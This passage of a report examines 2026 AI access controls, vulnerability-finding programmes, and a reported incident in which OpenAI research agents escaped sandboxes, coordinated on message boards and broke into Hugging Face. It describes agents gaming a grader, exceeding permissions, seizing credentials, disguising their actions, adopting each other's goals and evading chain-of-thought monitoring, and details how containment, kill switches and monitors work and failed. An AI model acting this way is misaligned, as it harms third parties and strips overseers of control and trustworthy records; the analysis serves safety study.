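Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a lower count, with only 217 entries marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, 193 were awaiting a report, 1,654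 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

The difference between 217 and 629 matters because it changes how fast repair appears to be. Garrity's count rose by only 15 between September and November, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. The ledger hides a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity (2026) had already pointed out in September that the two sets of figures didn't match, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

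Even Anthropic's higher figure suggests slow repair. On 22 May, the dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to a copy posted by Openwall (2026), a security project. If all 629 repairs made by November were for flaws reported before 22 May, maintainers would still have repaired only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months. The true share is higher if some of the May reports were duplicates, and lower if, as seems likely, many of the repairs were for later reports. Either way, halving every three months looks optimistic for open-source software.

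Large companies seem to have moved faster. Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found, according to devtake, which is more than the total number of entries Garrity found marked as fixed. Anthropic reported in May that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These partners chose to take part and have staff to make the fixes, whereas the hundreds of open-source projects on the dashboard received reports whether or not they had anyone free to deal with them.

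Some of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Among the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. A false or exaggerated report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent on a real repair.

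In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to hide the details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the head start has achieved.

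### From a repair to a protected computer

Defenders have been repairing more software flaws than ever, and researchers have been finding more too. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the figure for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). These totals include work with many models, so they don't show how much the restricted ones contributed.

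The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. This is only partly reassuring, because if the total doubles to 100,000 and the share stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many flaws, or about 1,400. The share could also rise later, since attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws.

*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports from Microsoft's data that real attacks cluster in a small group of flaws with serious effects. This makes a short head start more useful, because defenders who could predict which flaws those are and repair them first would gain far more protection than the 29 per cent in the slow case suggests. But prediction may become harder as AI makes more kinds of flaw easy to exploit. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Garrity has traced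 to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic claimed, although it could also mean that repairs came in time.

A patch protects people only once they install it. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw already under attack was 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*), which is close to the three-month halving time in the example. Other flaws may take longer because they are less urgent, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take.

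Attackers often need only days to exploit a disclosed flaw. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (Axios, 2026) describes an attacker who turned a newly disclosed critical flaw into a working exploit in nine hours. Experts told Axios they expected that, over the next two to three years, attackers would start automating before defenders saw gains from AI. If they are right, a head start of five or six months would run out while attackers still had that advantage.

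Fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the fixed code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares it with the old code can see where the flaw was. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such published fixes to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A flaw that a Glasswing partner finds may therefore become easier to attack in the days between the fix and the update, unless developers publish the two together.

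Several figures needed to judge the argument are missing. Nobody knows how many serious flaws remain undiscovered in widely used software, so a count of repairs doesn't show what share of the danger has been removed. The public totals don't show how long flaws of each severity take to repair after they are reported, or how many computers have received the repairs. It is also unclear how often attackers with an open model would find flaws that defenders have already fixed. If the overlap is small, defenders could repair thousands of flaws and leave attackers with nearly as many openings as before.

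### Biology has no patch to install

In cybersecurity, a defender can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws in her own code that an attacker would have found. This doesn't work in biological defence, because a researcher who used a model to look for dangerous changes to a virus would create the information that the restriction is meant to keep from attackers, and the human immune system can't be patched the way software can.

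Defenders can still use the time well. Companies that make DNA to order can improve their checks on what customers buy, and governments can improve disease monitoring, ventilation and stocks of protective equipment. Most of this takes years and doesn't require access to the restricted model. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than earlier vaccines, but still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Their developers also knew which virus they were fighting, which defenders wouldn't learn from a head start on an AI model.

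Delaying wide access to a model has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access would add 0.2 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people. A six-month delay would avoid 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 10,000 expected deaths. But this benefit comes only once, and the added risk begins when the restriction ends and continues every year. Preparation can have a more lasting benefit, since a software flaw repaired during the delay usually stays repaired.

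The case for gating in biology therefore depends more on keeping the capability restricted for a long time, and nobody has shown that this is possible. AISI warns that its cybersecurity estimates cannot be applied to other abilities. The closest figure is Epoch's general lag of four months, which is not specific to viruses. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that people can remove an open model's safeguards against biological misuse as well as those against hacking. If open models gained the most dangerous biological abilities a few months after closed ones, gating would have postponed the danger, but defenders would have accomplished little in that time.

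### What a delay costs and what it is worth

Rival developers keep working while honest users wait for access. In June, a software company outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to check its own code, but both it and criminals could download GLM-5.2. Z.ai later published its own ledger, which listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If defenders can get comparable help elsewhere, the main effect of a long restriction may be that the developer imposing it loses customers and influence.

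But gating is probably not the main reason American companies choose Chinese models. The chairmen's investigation points to price and customisation, and the capabilities that Anthropic withholds have little to do with customer service or stocktaking. Waiting mainly hurts security teams and researchers who need the restricted capabilities and cannot get approval.

Open models have also helped some defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, told the same outlet that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points fit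 the patching figures. A defence can spread easily once it is built, but many organisations that need it are slow to install anything.

Even a delay as short as Z.ai's two weeks can help if people are repairing flaws quickly. In the fast case, extending a six-month head start by two weeks raises the share repaired from 75 to nearly 78 per cent. Out of 10,000 flaws, that means repairing about 270 more that attackers would otherwise have found open. In the slow case, the same two weeks would add about 200 repairs. The extra repairs help everyone who installs them, including people who never had access to the model.

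A restriction usually does the most good in its early months. In the fast case, defenders repair about 21 per cent of the flaws in the first month and under 7 per cent in the sixth, while excluded users lose roughly as much each month. This is a reason to plan an end to the restriction, especially once an open model can do the same work. Anthropic had moved in this direction by September, when it let Fable search for flaws. It still restricted exploit writing, where Mythos 5 had scored well above GLM-5.3.

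## Do access controls help when the AI itself breaks its limits?

Access tiers govern who may use a model. But before any customer uses it, the developer runs it in training, in tests and on staff projects. Some safeguards are often off during this period, because testers learn little about what a model can do if it refuses to try. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that testing a model ahead of its release does not catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. Vetting customers cannot prevent any serious damage an AI does at that stage.

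In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all given it information about their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, giving themselves extra permissions or faking results. The count doesn't measure how common such behaviour is, but it shows there was already reason before that summer to doubt the premise that danger comes only from users.

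### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. Greenblatt himself works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

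The trouble started while OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. It was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Many of the agents, copies of a model running with tools, worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI had given them no way to contact each other or reach the internet, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software. On 12 May, an agent used that service to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, another agent used it to get onto the internet.

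An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not grasp its significance. They treated the outage as a security problem, rebuilt the service, and restarted the company's hacking tests.

Those tests used ExploitGym, the set of 898 known flaws on which Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were also scored. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which are probably impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

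The agents were trying to get a passing score. They quickly worked out how to produce the answer each task required, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the answers they already had.

The two accounts differ slightly on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a primary reason was to search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to study the grader.

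At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. An internal research model did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

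Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI first noticed a problem on 19 July, when an alert flagged unusual use of credentials. Agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days earlier. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, on 20 July, and disclosed its role on 21 July. It then locked away the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. It said the incident had not affected customer data.

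### Protections that covered only customers

OpenAI had strong safeguards at the time but had built them around its customers. The classifiers and review systems that protect public products did not run during these tests. Neither did the software that reads a model's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's standard software and instructions made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them in this test.

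A hundredfold reduction may still leave too much risk when a company runs many agents at once. Suppose 1 per cent of 20,000 unprotected agents, or 200, would attack the systems around them. The reduction would still leave two. In July, one agent that found a way through could tell hundreds of others.

These agents were misaligned even if they were only trying to get a good score, because misalignment includes using means that nobody intended. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. He is right that they were pursuing the test they had been given, and neither investigation describes any larger ambition. But several agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, then resumed when a fellow agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline,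 which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

The investigators' evidence has limits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which left out the earlier training episodes and the later attack on its own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say they noted every important removal.

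Their most worrying finding is that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions. All the cases they saw were minor. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and these agents had begun to falsify theirs because they expected someone to read them.

### Government websites and other discoveries

Over the following weeks, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had read public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator,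 and had accessed Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything.

In a more serious case, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at government sites in five states. It could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

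These episodes vary in seriousness. An agent that looks up census figures to answer a question is doing roughly what a person would do, and OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research of this kind. The attempted hack was different because nobody had asked for one. Uncertainty about who ran some of the agents is also a problem. When a vetted customer misuses a model, the developer has a name and an account to investigate, but a government office that finds an unknown agent on its website may not know whom to call.

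Public officials were less forgiving than Woodward. In August, state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They cited reports that an agent had left notes for later agents on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures.

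### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents may have corrupted each other through the message board, or each might have behaved as badly alone. OpenAI lists agents adopting each other's goals as one cause of the incident, and the agent that went ahead after reading "GO" is an example. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group.

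A small increase in contact between agents could turn an isolated fault into a widespread one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent that sees another cheat has a 40 per cent chance of copying it. If each cheating agent is seen by two agents that have not seen cheating before, it leads 0.8 more agents to cheat on average, and the cheating dies out. If it is seen by three, the average is 1.2, and the cheating spreads until few unexposed agents are left. Real networks are messier, because neighbours overlap and some agents would have cheated anyway.

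A developer that tests agents one at a time can miss this danger, because an agent that is honest when working alone may copy a cheat when working in a team. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Suppose each cheating agent exposes three others to its cheat. If such training cut the chance of copying from 40 to 30 per cent, each cheating agent would lead an average of 0.9 others to cheat instead of 1.2, and the cheating would die out.

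### Treating the model as an insider

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies have long managed this risk among their staff by checking identities, limiting each person's privileges and logging what people do. Nadella wants them to treat AI models the same way. He also wants the controls that limit a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them.

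This amounts to tiered access for the AI as well as for its users. A major advantage is that it does not depend on the model's intentions. The agent that took "GO" for permission went ahead because it decided for itself what counted as authorisation. If a separate system had controlled the permissions, a message from another agent would not have changed what it could do.

But the barrier that failed in July was already outside the model. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the surrounding software. A model trained to find software flaws can discover several of these in a week, while rules for human insiders are designed for ordinary employees, who can't. Each control outside the model is therefore also a possible target, so Nadella's advice to assume from the start that the model is compromised is sensible. His call for tamper-proof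 records is also sensible, given the falsified transcripts.

Nadella also recommends that no single model verify its own work. Using several models helps only to the extent that they are independent. Agents accepted goals from one another in July, so a model assigned to check another might adopt that model's goals, and Nadella warns against relying on one opaque model to watch another. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". This is almost the opposite of the claim that mutual trust can make supercapability safe, although that claim is about trust between developers and users, and he is writing about trust in models.

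### A failure of security or of alignment?

Security professionals mostly blamed the July attack on poor precautions, while AI safety researchers saw it as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position. They agree that OpenAI did not protect itself well enough and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they think controlling more capable agents will take new research, usable tools and companies organised to adopt them. They also want developers to be liable for what their agents do.

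OpenAI's findings on the July attack support them. The company says its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing the monitors on an attack it already knew about, after using what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising such behaviour. A different kind of attack might be harder to spot. The alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they largely failed to act on the warning signs in May.

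Kapoor and Narayanan argue that extra spending on control will achieve more than extra spending on alignment. Their case is strong for the near term, since a company can add a monitor in weeks but nobody knows how to guarantee a model's goals. The choice is less clear-cut than it sounds, because good alignment leaves the controls fewer escape attempts to stop. A barrier that stops 99 per cent of attempts may be enough if agents try to escape in one run out of a million. If they try in one run out of a hundred, it lets through one escape in every 10,000 runs.

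Kapoor and Narayanan are also somewhat reassured that "rogue" behaviour became obvious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. But an early warning is much less useful if the next models get better at concealment before companies respond, and some of July's agents were already researching concealment. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during development.

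### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new containment measures are a practical trial of the control approach. In October, the company said that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), its reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. The company had its own strongest models attack this environment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for a company to learn this from its own test than from a victim, but the result also shows that OpenAI's engineers had not anticipated every route.

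According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how. Each research job needs permission whenever it asks the model for more output. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and rejects the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, requests fail by default, so an agent can't keep running by disabling the switch.

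Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the roughly five days in July when agents used the message board. They posted an average of about nine messages and files a minute, or five or six every 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At July's average rate, the agents could have posted about 280 items in that time. In July, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop until eight days after the break-in.

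Halting a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done. Stopping an agent doesn't recover data it has stolen, and a program it has started on someone else's server may keep running.

The measures are mainly for research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for staff use and for released products, and Control Room does not cover the services customers use, which have their own shutdown arrangements. A customer's agent often needs the live internet to do its job, so disconnection, the simplest protection, is unavailable where most agents work. One company's rules also do not bind its rivals or the people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

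### Would more capable agents stay contained?

Anthony Aguirre, whose definition of Tool AI includes guaranteed control, thinks containment would eventually fail altogether. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to the people who built them. Anyone trying to control an unwilling agent would be up against something faster and better at strategy. Even a willing agent would think so much faster than its supervisors that they could only approve decisions they did not understand. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over more of those decisions.

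The July agents were far from superintelligent, so their behaviour can't prove him right, but it supports part of his argument. They took access to Hugging Face without permission because it was useful for their task, and some began collecting credentials and access for the benefit of the group. The rest of the record is less favourable to him. People could still read most of the agents' reasoning afterwards, and neither account describes any way for the agents to continue elsewhere when OpenAI began stopping the test runs. A company that owns the computers has a strong advantage over the software on them, at least until that software can obtain computers of its own.

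Aguirre's point about speed applies to AI well below superintelligence. At one per minute, a person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files the agents produced in five days. OpenAI and the outside investigators both had to use AI to understand what the agents had done. Such supervisors already depend on machines for much of what they know, and Aguirre expects that dependence to become complete.

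In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover. One possible route to a takeover begins with training that rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates that first step. OpenAI found that probing for hidden files and test code became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. Agents from that model later attacked another company to satisfy a grader. The incident doesn't show the remaining step, from gaming a grader to taking over. To take over, agents would have to keep their aims through many separate tasks, hide them from people who are now looking, and hold on to enough computing power to survive being switched off. None of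 the 2026 incidents involved all three. Christiano's estimate is an expert's judgement, and a single summer of incidents cannot confirm or refute it. But it counts against access controls even if it is far too high, because vetting customers would do nothing about this danger.

### Can such an AI still be an amplifier?

If an amplifier acts only through a person, a model that answers a biologist's question is still an amplifier, and so is a coding assistant whose changes she reads before accepting them. An agent that works for days with credentials, internet access and the power to start other agents is not an amplifier. A person still chooses the goal, but the agent chooses the means. In July, OpenAI's researchers asked only for answers to a test, and the damage came from the means used to get them.

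Permissions can partly restore human oversight. An agent might read and draft freely but need a person's approval before it spends money, uses a new credential or changes anything outside its own workspace. That person could then review ten important actions a day instead of thousands of trivial ones. This only works if the agent can't get around the software that enforces the approvals, and if someone has correctly predicted which actions will matter. Waiting for approval also loses some of the speed that makes long tasks worth delegating, so a company under pressure will be tempted to loosen the permissions gradually.

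An agent with wide permissions is more like an employee than a tool. Employers get a lot of valuable work from people they cannot watch constantly. They manage the risk by limiting what each employee can reach, rather than by checking the customers, and they answer for the harm if an employee breaks into another company.

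## Can safety controls improve as fast as the models?

Developers have to keep rebuilding their controls because a barrier that contains one model may not contain the next. Many expect to manage this through iterative deployment, in which they release a model in steps, learn from how people use it, strengthen the controls and then widen access. This works only if the controls improve at least as fast as the models.

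### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes the optimistic case that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology", and gives the internet as its example. Engineers built up encryption, monitoring and emergency response teams, and these, rather than any single policy or company, reduced the risk "to a level society could live with", which meets only the looser standard of safety.

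Outsiders also find problems that a developer has missed. Researchers at Amazon found the technique that led Anthropic to train a new classifier for Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic had kept the model in its laboratory until it seemed perfect, it might have learned about the technique much later.

Iterative deployment works only if early failures are small, visible and reversible, and if the company has time to correct them before a more capable model arrives. A chatbot's wrong answer to a chemistry homework question meets all of these conditions. A break-in that exposes private data is not reversible, because the data can't be made private again. In biology, the first serious failure could be an epidemic. Failures also aren't always visible. OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice the July break-in.

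Developers have little time to make corrections between model releases. Anthropic released versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A correction that takes longer than two or three months will therefore arrive after the next model. Developers can easily train a classifier to block a known trick in that time, but they may not be able to learn how to give a model reliably good goals, because that depends on research that nobody can schedule.

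### How a safety framework works

Companies have adopted safety frameworks partly to keep their releases from getting ahead of their controls. Under such a framework, a company defines a threshold, a level of capability it considers dangerous, and tests whether new models have reached it. If one has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it continues.

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rates models with dangerous cybersecurity capabilities High or Critical, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. A Critical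 model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

No test can measure these abilities completely. A company can try a model on a few browsers and operating systems, but experts have to judge whether its success would extend to "many" critical systems. A model can also do more after the test than during it if people give it better tools or run many copies together. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI once combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Testing a single agent might reveal little about what such a group could do.

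The Preparedness Framework is also OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires and that OpenAI will continue to develop it. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision was reasonable because the framework had no rating above Critical to separate Astra from a much more dangerous successor. But when a model reaches the limit, OpenAI could also relax its rules instead of tightening them.

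### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold, which is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

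However, the pause implies that some of that work had been going on without the protections that OpenAI now considered necessary. The tests detected the capability only after the model had acquired it.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In another assessment, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

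OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then OpenAI also had better test results for its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack, with very hard tasks and bait systems that a cheating agent might try to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the bait systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

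Monitoring, an important control, became weaker with Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Axios reported. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, but OpenAI called the decline serious. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's reasoning, so the decline is direct evidence against assuming that controls improve along with capability. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying on several other layers of protection, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would need stronger monitoring methods.

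### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to OpenAI, its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added the response.

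In both accounts, different senior staff were responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those staff still formed a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team had the whole picture any more, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain did. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra roughly a week after the reported break-up, so the company was still testing for dangerous capabilities. The warning doesn't show whether OpenAI had become better or worse at spotting risks that span more than one subject, such as a misaligned model with exceptional hacking skills.

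### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development for safety.

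Fortune also reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pause development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's pause was narrower, since smaller training runs and tests continued under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the requirement as slowing development until the right safeguards were ready, which is closer to what OpenAI did.

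OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. On 20 September, another agent got out. While working on a search exercise, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to internet addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown had failed.

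OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking. It had noticed the problem in minutes, compared with days in July, and nobody has reported serious damage. But the model still found a gap that OpenAI's engineers had missed, even though the company had just spent weeks strengthening its isolation.

Eight days into the second pause, OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been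 especially welcome.

This is better evidence of restraint than the first delay, because OpenAI had already released the original Astra and faced pressure to improve on it. It is also evidence that alignment doesn't improve steadily. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, yet the next version fell short of the company's standard. The persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks can also lead it to look for a way around a rule instead of stopping.

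On the day it confirmed the delay, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities and behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

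A threshold usually lets work continue until a test detects danger, whereas a safety case requires the company to show in advance why the work is safe. A safety case therefore makes it harder to treat a lack of evidence of danger as reassurance. But if the company both writes the argument and decides whether to accept it, the safety case's value still depends largely on how willing the company is to reject its own work.

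By November, OpenAI had divided its safeguards into three stages (research, use by staff and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. OpenAI then has to rely much more on the model's alignment, so better isolation during training cannot fully make up for slow progress on alignment.

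### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. The general argument for such a change is that when a careful company stops alone, less careful ones keep going and may take the lead. The world then loses the careful company's influence over standards and gains little safety. This argument is strongest when rivals would build much the same model within months.

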